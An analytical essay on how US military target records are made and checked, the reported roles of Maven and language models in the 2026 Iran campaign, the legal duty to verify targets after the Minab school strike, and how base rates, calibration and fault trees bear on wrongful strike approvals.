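# Verifying Intelligence Inputs to AI-Enabled Military Targeting, and the Risk of Adversarial Corruption

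## How a target record is made and where AI enters

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and how to attack it. The information armed forces use for this is often incomplete and sometimes old. It includes satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals, informants' reports, and files that analysts compiled years before. The United States now does much of this work with software that includes artificial intelligence. Its main platform is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war against Iran.

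That speed does not make the inputs accurate. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab that a US target record still listed as military. A record can become wrong simply because it is old. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately by altering what a targeting system's sensors detect, the data it stores or the data it was trained on. This is called adversarial corruption. Verification means establishing before an attack that an object is what its target record describes. It is the safeguard against both kinds of error, and the law of war requires it.

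The American process from sensor to attack has eight steps: collection, interpretation, entry in a database, nomination, vetting, validation, approval and a final check. Public doctrine describes much of it.

### From sensor to database

Satellites, drones, radars, listening posts and human sources collect raw material. An analyst then interprets it, deciding from an image, for example, that the long shed beside the pier is a naval workshop. That judgement goes into a database entry called the target record, which contains what the site is, where it is and why US forces may attack it.

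According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies the target record, including a code that labels the site as a military target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) provides and examines the satellite imagery. Officers at the regional headquarters (US Central Command for Iran) create the strike coordinates and are responsible for checking what the agencies send them. Intelligence officers should use NGA imagery to update old DIA data, but the newspaper reports that they sometimes do not in the opening days of a war.

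At the third step, the record can lose information about how reliable a label is. The analyst who called the shed a workshop may have been fairly sure or guessing, and the picture may have been sharp or bad. Unless the record includes these details, the next reader sees only "workshop".

### From record to strike list

Doctrine, the standing guidance on how US forces operate, governs the remaining steps. The public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version. Bloomberg's reporters read it, and the Los Angeles Times carried their account in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*.

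A nomination is a proposal to put a target record on a strike list. The doctrine has two kinds. An analyst first nominates a site for development, which opens an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal information. Once the site has passed review, part of the force (usually a component such as the air forces) nominates it for attack within a set period.

Target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, comes between the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterization, or that may serve both military and civilian purposes. They reason that if the intelligence agencies had to vet every target, the hard cases would get too little attention. The commander may proceed despite an agency's doubts. The 2026 revision kept vetting optional, according to the Los Angeles Times,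 whose sources describe vetting as a review of new imagery and of any disagreement about what a site is.

The capacity argument is serious, but it depends on the commander picking out the doubtful records beforehand, and a record that is merely out of date may look ordinary.

Target validation is a separate review from vetting, despite the similar name. A board or similar body asks whether attacking the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when forces may fire. If the record mistakenly describes a clinic as a barracks, the board can correctly conclude that a barracks is a lawful objective and that destroying it would serve the campaign. Checking whether the building is in fact a barracks is part of vetting. The 2018 text describes validation as applying to "vetted" candidates, even though the paragraph before makes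 vetting optional.

Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The list helps only if someone has recognised a place as protected.

Validated targets go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on attacking them. The components nominate targets from these lists for the coming period, staff merge the nominations into one ranked draft, and the joint force commander approves, amends or rejects it. The draft may contain more targets than the available aircraft and weapons can attack, so staff draw a cut line. An incorrect record is therefore more likely to lead to a strike if it ranks near the top of the draft than if it ranks near the bottom.

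The last check comes during mission planning and execution. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to ask whether a target still contributes to the objectives, whether its location is accurate and how the attack will affect other friendly operations. They also call for attention to positive identification, which means identifying the target from its observed characteristics. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful military objective, the force must cancel or suspend the attack.

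### Deliberate and dynamic targets

A deliberate target is one that planners know about in advance and prepare to attack. Typical examples are airfields and headquarters buildings, which may be on a list for decades before anyone orders a strike. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these are already on a list but not in that day's plan, while others are new, such as a missile launcher that a drone has just spotted on a road. On-call targets fall between the two types, because planners prepare an attack and then wait for the target to appear.

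For dynamic targets, the sequence becomes a shorter, faster loop that the doctrine calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of intelligence but accept less detail. A single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can complete most of the loop by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

The typical mistake also differs. Analysts may misidentify a vehicle on a road, whereas with a fixed building the doubt is usually whether it is still what it was when someone last looked. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that current military AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets and much less with static ones that analysts identified long ago. It draws on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Human reviewers look over the list of static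 targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems off, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes, so on this account the software is used only after a person has become suspicious.

### MIDB, MARS and Maven

The authoritative records are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which DIA runs. The Los Angeles Times dates the database to the 1980s, while *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (Route Fifty, 2019) describes its technology as from the 1990s. Both report that people enter much of the data by hand.

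Updating records by hand is slow. In the mid-2010s, some US records on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them. A similar effort began in 2017 for several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Not every new observation reaches MIDB, either. The Los Angeles Times reports that at least two tools analysts use to comment on imagery have historically had no connection to it, so an analyst can record a change there without the target record being updated.

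The Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that MIDB did not meet current needs. Its replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which DIA began developing in 2018. As GAO noted, MARS has to take in many types of data, including signals and text, and DIA intends it to automate much of the data entry that people now do. Both systems are in use today, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule, and the 2026 doctrine still treats MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists.

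Staff use Maven mainly to work with records rather than to store them, and they plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. According to a senior Pentagon official cited by Harper, Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Press accounts describe its inputs only in general terms, as satellites, surveillance platforms and other intelligence. Since MIDB is the national database for target lists, a fixed target that appears in Maven presumably comes from a MIDB record in most cases. If so, the judgement behind a target shown in Maven can be very old.

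### What each kind of AI does

Maven and MIDB's successor are decision-support systems, which gather, sort or rank information for a person who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems have existed since the 1970s. Newer versions use several quite different techniques.

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. After its developers have trained it on many labelled examples, it might label a patch of a satellite image "launcher", "truck" or "neither". It also gives the label a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, with a higher number meaning stronger support for that label. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked, under conditions like those of actual use, that about nine in ten objects scoring 0.9 are correctly labelled.

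Another is data fusion, also called sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, which brings together data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Their account relies partly on Palantir's own claims, and they warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it. "Fusing" can also mean just showing several feeds on one screen, which leaves the viewer to combine them.

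Targeting systems also use language models, which read and write text. At the start of the Iran war, the one inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude, and accounts of its role differ. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on two people familiar with the process, that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian as reporting that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes a still narrower role, in which Claude scans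 and summarises documents while Maven suggests targets and helps to rank them.

The accounts may disagree less than they seem to. The Post's sources credit the list to the combined system, which would be consistent with Claude doing the reading and other software doing the ranking. And a point of interest that an officer then nominates would look much like a suggested target to an outsider. But nearly all of the reporting rests on unnamed sources, so it remains unclear which component produced the ranking. The accounts may also be out of date, because hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration barred Anthropic's technology from government use and gave agencies six months to remove it.

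Placed along the chain, the reported uses look like this:

| Step | Reported use of AI | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Alerts when incoming data match a rule the user has set | Wood and colleagues |
| Interpretation | Image classifiers, data fusion, language software for texts and intercepts | Wood and colleagues |
| Database entry | Largely manual in MIDB; MARS is to automate much of it | Route Fifty |
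| Nomination and ranking | Maven suggests and ranks; the language model's share is disputed | A News, Albergotti, The New York Times |
| Vetting | No established use reported; some experts hope for automated checks against public maps | Los Angeles Times |
| Validation | Automated reasoning about legal grounds | The Decoder |
| Approval | No AI decision reported; the commander decides | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
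| Last check | Image comparison at a reviewer's request | Albergotti |

AI is used most in interpretation and ranking, and little in the steps where someone checks whether the record is true. Press reports are a poor guide to classified software, so this difference may be smaller than it looks.

### Two directions of error

A classifier can miss a launcher or mistake a truck for one, and its operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a drone films 10 launchers and 90 trucks. If the operator accepts the label "launcher" only at a score of 0.9 or more, the classifier picks out 6 launchers and 1 truck. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, it picks out 9 launchers and 12 trucks. It then misses 1 launcher instead of 4, but more than half of the vehicles it picks out are trucks.

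Engineers would call the overlooked launcher a miss and the mislabelled truck a false alarm. The same terms apply to a check on target records, but the check is looking for mistakes in the records. A miss occurs when it accepts a wrong record, and a false alarm when it rejects a correct one. If a classifier labels a truck a launcher and a reviewer lets the label stand, the classifier has raised a false alarm and the reviewer has made a miss.

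When a check misses a problem, it becomes more likely that something that should be spared will be attacked. If no later step catches the problem, the result is a wrong approval, in which a civilian object is approved for attack in the belief that it is military. False alarms can also do harm, because they make it more likely that a target that could be attacked is left alone, and a launcher that nobody strikes may fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to weigh the risk to civilians against the danger of not striking an urgent target, and they accept that the balance will differ between a major war and a limited operation.

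Institutions may lean towards tolerating misses. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces are deploying these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. With that aim, a false alarm is visible at once because it removes a target from the list, while a miss may not be discovered until after the strike, if it ever is. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the kind of target. A launcher may drive off during a second check, but a building on a decades-old list will usually still be there the next day.

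## What it means to verify a target

To verify a target, staff have to establish that its record is still right about what the object is and where it is on the day of the attack, because a record that was accurate in 2012 may be wrong by 2026.

Several other procedures have names similar to verification, and a target with a wrong record can pass all of them. A clinic recorded as a barracks can pass target validation, which takes the record's description as given. Positive identification happens during the mission, when the crew compares what they see with what they expect. If the target folder contains a photograph of the same roof and gate, the crew will correctly identify the clinic as the building in the folder. For a vehicle on a road, positive identification includes much of what verification requires, because the crew has to judge from shape and behaviour whether it is a launcher at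 all. For a fixed building, it mostly confirms that the weapon is aimed at the intended place.

Software engineers use "verification and validation" in another sense. For them, verification means checking that a program meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in real conditions. A program required only to return the database label for any coordinates passes software verification if it always does so, even though it will always return "barracks" for the clinic. Software validation might expose the problem, but only if the testers compared the labels with buildings on the ground instead of with the database.

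### The duty in Article 57

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or orders an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and is neither civilian nor specially protected. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but it accepts that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires it to take feasible precautions to verify its targets, according to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025).

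"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) lists the main factors as the information available, the time for checking and the technical means, and notes that no fixed set of measures applies to every strike. The duty therefore concerns effort, so a commander who made every feasible check has not broken this rule even if the strike hit a clinic. Skipping a feasible check does break it, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats that as a separate violation from attacking a civilian object.

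Commanders may rely on what intelligence agencies send them, but they must check it. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, in a passage Voss quotes, commanders cannot be expected to know the objective personally, but if they have even slight doubt, they must call for more information and, if need be, order reconnaissance. Their evaluation of the information must include "a serious check of its accuracy". A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal added that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on potential targets. Part of the duty to verify therefore falls before the war, when there is time to build such a system.

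The age of a record also matters legally. Article 52 of the protocol defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The building's past is therefore relevant only as evidence of its current status.

### Doubt, and the American manual

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

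The presumption protects a school that someone suspects of military use, but not one that an old record lists as a naval building. Someone reading that record would not know the building is a school, so no doubt would arise and the presumption would not apply.

The US Department of Defense rejected the presumption in the first edition of its Law of War Manual, in 2015. It argued that customary law contained no such rule, that the rule might demand more certainty than war allows, and that it could encourage defenders to mix military and civilian objects. Academics and politicians criticized this position for years. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) describes the July 2023 revision, which reversed the position. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

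The revised rule is still weaker than the Red Cross commentary. Commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and comply with their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. Good faith means an honest and genuine belief that the target is military, and "mere speculation" is not enough. Voss reports that some lawyers read this test as requiring the belief to be reasonable as well as honest, while others think the text could permit a purely subjective standard. An officer who sincerely trusted a ten-year-old database entry would pass the subjective test, but under the stricter reading would also have to explain why trusting it was reasonable.

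The 2023 revision also added examples of feasible precautions. Staff can review how reliable the information behind a target is, check its location against no-strike lists, observe it again with surveillance aircraft, or confirm during the attack that it is the intended target. The example most relevant to old records is reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals and when new information or changed circumstances call for it. The manual still requires "feasible precautions" where the treaty requires "all feasible precautions", although two members of Congress had objected to the omission of "all" before the revision. It also states that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

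Voss adds two verification practices. One is to collect intelligence of a different kind from what is already in the folder. A satellite image cannot show the inside of a building, and an intercepted call reveals only what the speaker believes, so each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. The other is to list other identifications that fit the evidence and look for something that would rule them in or out. For example, an analyst with a blurred picture of what may be a missile support vehicle would ask how a large civilian van would look in the same picture.

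Intelligence collection priorities make verification harder. Commanders set these priorities, which according to Voss rarely include civilian objects. A target folder may contain no sign of a school because nobody was asked to look for one.

The July 2023 text appears to be the current version of the manual. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, quoted it as current in April 2026, and no later revision has become public. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, also cites a ProPublica investigation which found that the Pentagon had dismantled 90 percent of its teams for reducing civilian harm. Also in April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, and under the new text AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The duty to verify is the same as in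 2023, but fewer people may be available to carry it out, and they may have less time.

### Can "reasonable certainty" be a number?

US commanders commonly use the phrase "reasonably certain" when they identify a military objective. Lawyers have written extensively about how much certainty this requires, but the manual contains no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

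The first argument for stating confidence as a number is that words are easily misread. US intelligence agencies attach percentages to their terms, and Voss points out that "likely" can mean a chance as low as 55%. A commander who hears that a building is likely a barracks may treat that as nearly certain. If analysts assigned exactly 55% to each of 100 targets and the force attacked them all, about 45 would turn out to be misidentified. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2022 that its operations and intelligence staffs used different terms for certainty.

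Confidence expressed in words is also hard to check afterwards. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, the officer with authority to strike heard that the team was "beyond reasonably certain" that a car matched the threat it was tracking. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed three adults and seven children. If this team and others had given a probability for every strike, investigators could have compared those probabilities with the results and checked whether identifications rated 95% likely were correct about 95% of the time.

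The first argument against a numerical threshold is that circumstances differ, which counts against using one number for all cases but does not rule out numbers that vary. A threshold strict enough for a building that may be a school could be too strict for a launcher that is about to fire. Suppose that destroying a civilian object by mistake is *k* times as bad as sparing a real target, and that *p* is the probability that the object is military. Attacking does more good than harm only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With *k* at 9 the threshold is 90%, and with *k* at 99 it is 99%. The law contains no such ratio, and few commanders would want to approve one, but the formula shows that a numerical standard can depend on the stakes.

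The harder objection is that it is unclear how an analyst would estimate *p*. An insurer can count how many houses burn down each year, but an analyst judging whether a particular building still houses a naval unit has no comparable data, so "90%" may be only a guess. People who use the figure later in the targeting process could also take it to be more reliable than it is. Voss describes a habit among analysts of either fully accepting or rejecting uncertain evidence, which discards the uncertainty before anyone writes down a number.

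Numbers seem more useful in the analyst's estimate than in the legal standard. If an analyst reports "70%, from imagery six years old," the commander can question the estimate and investigators can later score it. A rule that 90% is enough would probably lead people to focus on reaching 90% rather than on whether the estimate was any good.

### Why a 90% classifier can be wrong 92% of the time

Accuracy figures for classifiers are easy to misread. Developers may report that a classifier is right 90% of the time, meaning it has a 90% chance of correctly labeling an object whose nature is already known. A commander needs to know the chance that an object is a target given that the classifier has flagged it, and that can be very far from 90%.

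In a hypothetical search of 10,000 objects, 1% are real targets. The classifier correctly labels 90% of the targets and 90% of the other objects.

| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged objects are targets, which is 8.3%. The classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of object, but there are 99 times as many other objects for it to be mistaken about. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

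P(target | flag) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

The base rate, which is the share of real targets among the objects searched, affects how many flags are right as much as the classifier does. If a classifier flags 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets, 50% of its flags will be right at a base rate of 10%, and 90% will be right at a base rate of 50%. For 90% of its flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, it would have to flag only about one in 1,000 non-targets instead of one in ten.

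An overall accuracy figure can hide this. A program that never flagged anything in this search would classify 99% of the objects correctly but find no targets. If testers compare software with human analysts using only pictures of tanks, the scores measure how often each recognises a tank, but not how often each mistakes a tractor for a tank or how many tractors there are where the system will be used. Weather, camera angle and camouflage can also change the scores.

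The calculation fits a search over a wide area, where most objects are harmless. On a list of sites that analysts have already studied, most entries may well be real targets, with few wrong records. A check on such a list can produce mostly false alarms. If 1% of the records are wrong and the check is right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong records, then 11 of every 12 records it rejects are correct. A reviewer who has seen ten false alarms in a row may approve the next flagged record without investigating it.

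A Völkerrechtsblog post argues that when commanders use AI to find targets, their duty to verify extends to the accuracy and reliability of the AI system. To assess its accuracy, a commander would need to know how often the system misses real targets, how often it flags other objects as targets, and roughly how common real targets are in the area (the base rate).

### Calibration, and the age of the evidence

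A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its labels are right. Engineers test this by running it on objects they have already identified and grouping the results by score. If 500 vehicles scored about 0.8 for "launcher" and 400 of them were launchers, the classifier is calibrated at that level. If only 300 were, it is overconfident.

Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. In a search where 1% of objects are targets, a classifier that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone distinguish targets from other objects.

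Calibration also does not carry over to a place with a different mix of vehicles. Suppose engineers tested a classifier on equal numbers of launchers and trucks, and found that 90% of vehicles scoring 0.9 were launchers. An army then uses it where 1% of vehicles are launchers and the rest are trucks. There are now 99 trucks for each launcher instead of one, so vehicles scoring 0.9 include nine launchers for every 99 trucks. Only about 8% of the vehicles shown on screen with a score of 0.9 are launchers, even if both kinds of vehicle look exactly as they did in the test.

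A classifier's confidence score describes only the data used to compute it, so it can't show whether a record is out of date. Suppose a classifier labels a building in a 2012 photograph "military" with a well-calibrated score of 0.97. If 2% of such buildings change use each year (an invented rate), about 75% of them are unchanged after 14 years. The chance that this one is military today is then roughly 0.97 × 0.75, or 73%. A perfect classifier would raise that figure only to about 75%, because the remaining doubt is about what may have changed since the photograph was taken, which a new photograph might resolve in minutes.

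A label typed in by hand may have no score. If software then uses the label as an input and ranks the target highly, the ranking adds no evidence that the label is true. Just Security raises this possibility for Maven, but it is unknown whether this happened at Minab.

### What was feasible at a fixed site

A missing check is hard to excuse in the case of the school at Minab. The building was a fixed site, and a wall had separated it from the neighbouring naval base since 2016 at the latest. Just Security considers strikes on such a site with data many years old "difficult to reconcile" with the duty to do everything feasible, given that the change was visible in unclassified satellite images. Völkerrechtsblog repeats the legal scholar Milanovic's argument that military staff could probably have identified the school, since journalists did so using only open sources. Kumar adds that Reuters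 found years of easily discoverable online activity about the school.

However, the journalists had only one building to check, and they knew which one it was. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, relay a former DIA analyst's account that the database held hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Kumar also notes that under the US manual, "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself violate the obligation to take precautions.

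If looking at a recent image and searching public maps and websites takes half an hour per site, checking a database of 200,000 sites would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 analysts working for a year. But a strike list is much shorter than the database. US forces reportedly hit nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, and checking 2,000 sites at that pace would take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 people. The half hour is a guess, and some sites would need new imagery or an analyst who reads Persian, but even at four hours per site, 200 people could check all 2,000 in a week.

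The armed forces also seem to have had their own standard. The same former analyst said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. If that rule covered the record, a five-year cycle would have required at least one review between the building of the wall and the strike, and a three-year cycle at least three. Such a review is hard to call impracticable if the armed forces' own rules required it, although the analyst also said that staff updated records far more slowly than the rules required.

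The remaining argument, lack of time and staff, is strongest for a launcher that may drive away within minutes. It is weaker for a fixed building struck on the first day of a war, because the side that chose the date also chose how long its analysts had. Kumar quotes commentators who argue similarly that a measure beyond a junior commander's authority may be feasible for someone more senior. An officer given 20 minutes to review a folder may have done everything possible in that time, but whoever set the limit may have been able to allow more.

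Woodcock and Dorsey worry that the standard will shift. If armed forces come to treat thousands of strikes in a few days as normal, they may judge what is feasible by what fits that schedule. This could happen without any change to the text of Article 57, because "feasible" already depends on circumstances, some of which the attacker creates.

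## Fault trees and how single errors combine

Most wrong records do not lead to a wrong approval, because a later check catches them. How many get through depends on how often each kind of error occurs, how often each check misses it, and how the misses combine. Engineers who work on missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants have long faced the same problem, and one of their main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of smaller failures that produce it.

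Bell Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in 1962 and Boeing then developed it for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models work with fault trees. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues' *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) called the 1981 handbook the leading technical source on the subject. NASA had turned away from this kind of probability calculation after an early one gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, and returned to it only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

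### Gates, faults and cut sets

The analyst chooses a top event, which is the unwanted outcome that the tree will explain. "Something goes wrong in targeting" would be too broad to analyse, and "a blurred photograph leads to a wrong approval" would leave out most of the causes. The analyst then works backward one step at a time, asking what could directly cause the top event and what could lead to each of those causes. The tree ends at basic events, which the analyst does not need, or does not have the data, to break down further.

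Gates connect the events. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a reactor gets its water through one valve, fed by two pumps side by side. The water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that is just enough to cause the top event. Here, the valve failure is one minimal cut set, and the two pump failures together are another.

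A fault tree can include events in which nothing breaks down. In an early battle of the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent an officer three messages, each amending the one before, and the messengers arrived in the wrong order. Every messenger delivered his message, but the mix-up still affected the battle. Vesely and colleagues call this a fault without a failure.

They also sort a component's faults by the conditions in which they occur. An image classifier has a primary fault if it mislabels a clear daytime photograph of the kind it was built for. It has a secondary fault if it mislabels a photograph taken in a dust storm, a condition its developers never prepared it for. A command fault occurs when a component works properly but at the wrong time or place, as when a classifier correctly labels the wrong building because the target record gave it the wrong coordinates.

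Under another fault-tree rule, if a component passes an error along when it works normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally and not count on a malfunction to stop the error. Target validation is such a component because the board takes the record's description as given. It therefore does not belong in the tree as a check on the record, however careful the board is.

### A tree for a wrong approval

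Suppose staff nominate 1,000 targets. All rates in this example are invented. A target's record can be wrong because it is outdated, software misclassified a new detection, or the location is incorrect. Three checks follow, and each check misses one in ten wrong records.

```
Wrong approval (AND: all four must occur)
├── The record is wrong (OR: any one is enough)
│   ├── It is outdated                           0.03
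│   ├── Software misclassified a new detection   0.015
│   └── Its location is wrong                    0.005
├── The image classifier misses the error        0.1
├── Fusion of other sources misses the error     0.1
└── Human vetting misses the error               0.1
```

For an OR gate with independent causes, the exact probability is one minus the chance that none of them occurs:

P(record wrong) = 1 − (0.97 × 0.985 × 0.995) ≈ 0.0493

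Adding the three rates gives 0.05, so about 50 of the 1,000 records are wrong. Engineers call this sum the rare-event approximation. It is slightly too high because it counts a record with two errors twice. Vesely and colleagues put its accuracy at within about 10% when each event has a probability below 0.1.

For the AND gate, the analyst multiplies, provided that the events are independent:

P(wrong approval) = 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005

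Over a list of 1,000 nominations, that comes to 0.05 expected wrong approvals, or one in every 20 lists. In the example, every wrong record describes a civilian object as military, but in practice some would point to an empty field or a different military site. The example also puts every nomination through all three checks, although vetting is optional in US doctrine. If staff skipped vetting for the whole list, the expected number of wrong approvals would rise to 0.5.

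The tree has three minimal cut sets, each with four events:

| Minimal cut set | Probability per nomination | Share of wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated record, and all three checks miss it | 0.00003 | 60% |
| Misclassified detection, and all three checks miss it | 0.000015 | 30% |
| Wrong location, and all three checks miss it | 0.000005 | 10% |

Vesely and colleagues measure the importance of a component by the share of the total that comes from cut sets containing it. Outdated records are the most important input, at 60%. Each check scores 100%, because it appears in every cut set. Halving the number of outdated records would reduce the expected wrong approvals from 0.05 to 0.035, while halving the miss rate of any one check would reduce them to 0.025. The better investment depends on the cost of each, which the tree does not include.

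Nuclear engineers also have a formula for parts that break unnoticed between inspections, and it works well for records that go out of date. If parts break at a rate of λ per year and someone inspects them every T years, the average share that is broken is about λT/2, because on average half an interval has passed since the last inspection. Suppose 2% of buildings change use each year and staff review each record every three years. The share of outdated records is then 0.02 × 3 / 2 = 0.03, the rate used in the example. With a review every five years, the longest interval the former DIA analyst gave for the US rules, the share is 0.05 and the expected number of wrong approvals rises to 0.07.

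Continuous monitoring would help much more. Among monitored parts, the average share that is broken is roughly the breakage rate times the repair time. If software spotted every change of use immediately and staff corrected the record within a month, fewer than 2 records in 1,000 would be outdated, instead of 30. Both formulas assume that the inspection or monitor finds every change, including changes that don't alter the outside of a building.

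### Failures nobody listed

A fault tree contains only the failures that the analyst considered credible, as Vesely and colleagues state. Leaving out a cause in effect gives it a probability of zero. Suppose the example omits a cause that affects one record in 1,000 and that none of the three checks can detect. That cause alone would add one wrong approval per 1,000 nominations, 20 times the calculated total.

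Engineers know from long experience how pumps and valves fail. It is harder to predict how a learned classifier will fail, because its developers did not write the rules it uses to sort images and cannot check those rules for mistakes by reading them. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) are based at the US Department of Defense and two research organisations that work with it. Their paper, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, reports that AI algorithms often fail in unexpected ways, that a small change in the input may change the output chaotically, and that testers cannot try every condition. It suggests a shared database of hazards common to AI systems, so that each team does not have to start its list from nothing.

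*The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) uses trees to search systematically for what could make a perception system fail in each environment where it will operate, then directs data collection to the hardest cases. This should leave fewer gaps than ad hoc testing, but someone still has to think of each environment.

### A failure rate for learned software

The calculation also needs a rate for every basic event. For machinery, engineers take these from operating records. Vesely and colleagues report that active parts, such as pumps and relays, generally fail more than once in 10,000 demands. They remark that extreme precision "is not believed!" and want only the right order of magnitude.

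*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that civil aircraft guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities for ordinary software. A program does not wear out like a pump, so any mistake in it was there from the start. The guidance therefore calls for a more rigorous development process where a mistake would have worse consequences.

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, departs from this practice and puts a learned image detector into a fault tree as a basic event. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The detector is fixed after training, so it will always give the same answer to the same image, right or wrong. What varies is which images the camera delivers. The failure probability is therefore the combined probability of all the images that the detector gets wrong:

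P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the chance that image x occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the detector gets that image wrong and 0 otherwise.

This definition is sensible, but it makes the rate depend on both the detector and its surroundings. Suppose the image classifier in the targeting example misses 5% of wrong records when the photographs are clear and 55% when they are hazy. If 10% of the photographs are hazy, its overall miss rate is 0.1, as in the tree. In a week when half of them are hazy, the miss rate is 0.3 and the expected number of wrong approvals triples to 0.15, although the software has not changed. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) draws the same contrast with machinery, which typically fails in predictable and repeatable ways.

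Repetition also helps less, because a fixed classifier that misreads a photograph will make the same mistake if it runs on that photograph again, whereas a pump that fails to start may start on the second attempt.

Even if the surroundings stay the same, measuring the rate takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that testers would need 26,393 independent images to be 99.9% sure that the detector's measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one. To measure the miss rate of a check on target records with the same precision, testers would need that many wrong records. If 5% of records are wrong, collecting them would mean establishing the truth about more than half a million sites. Planting false entries instead would take far less work, but planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

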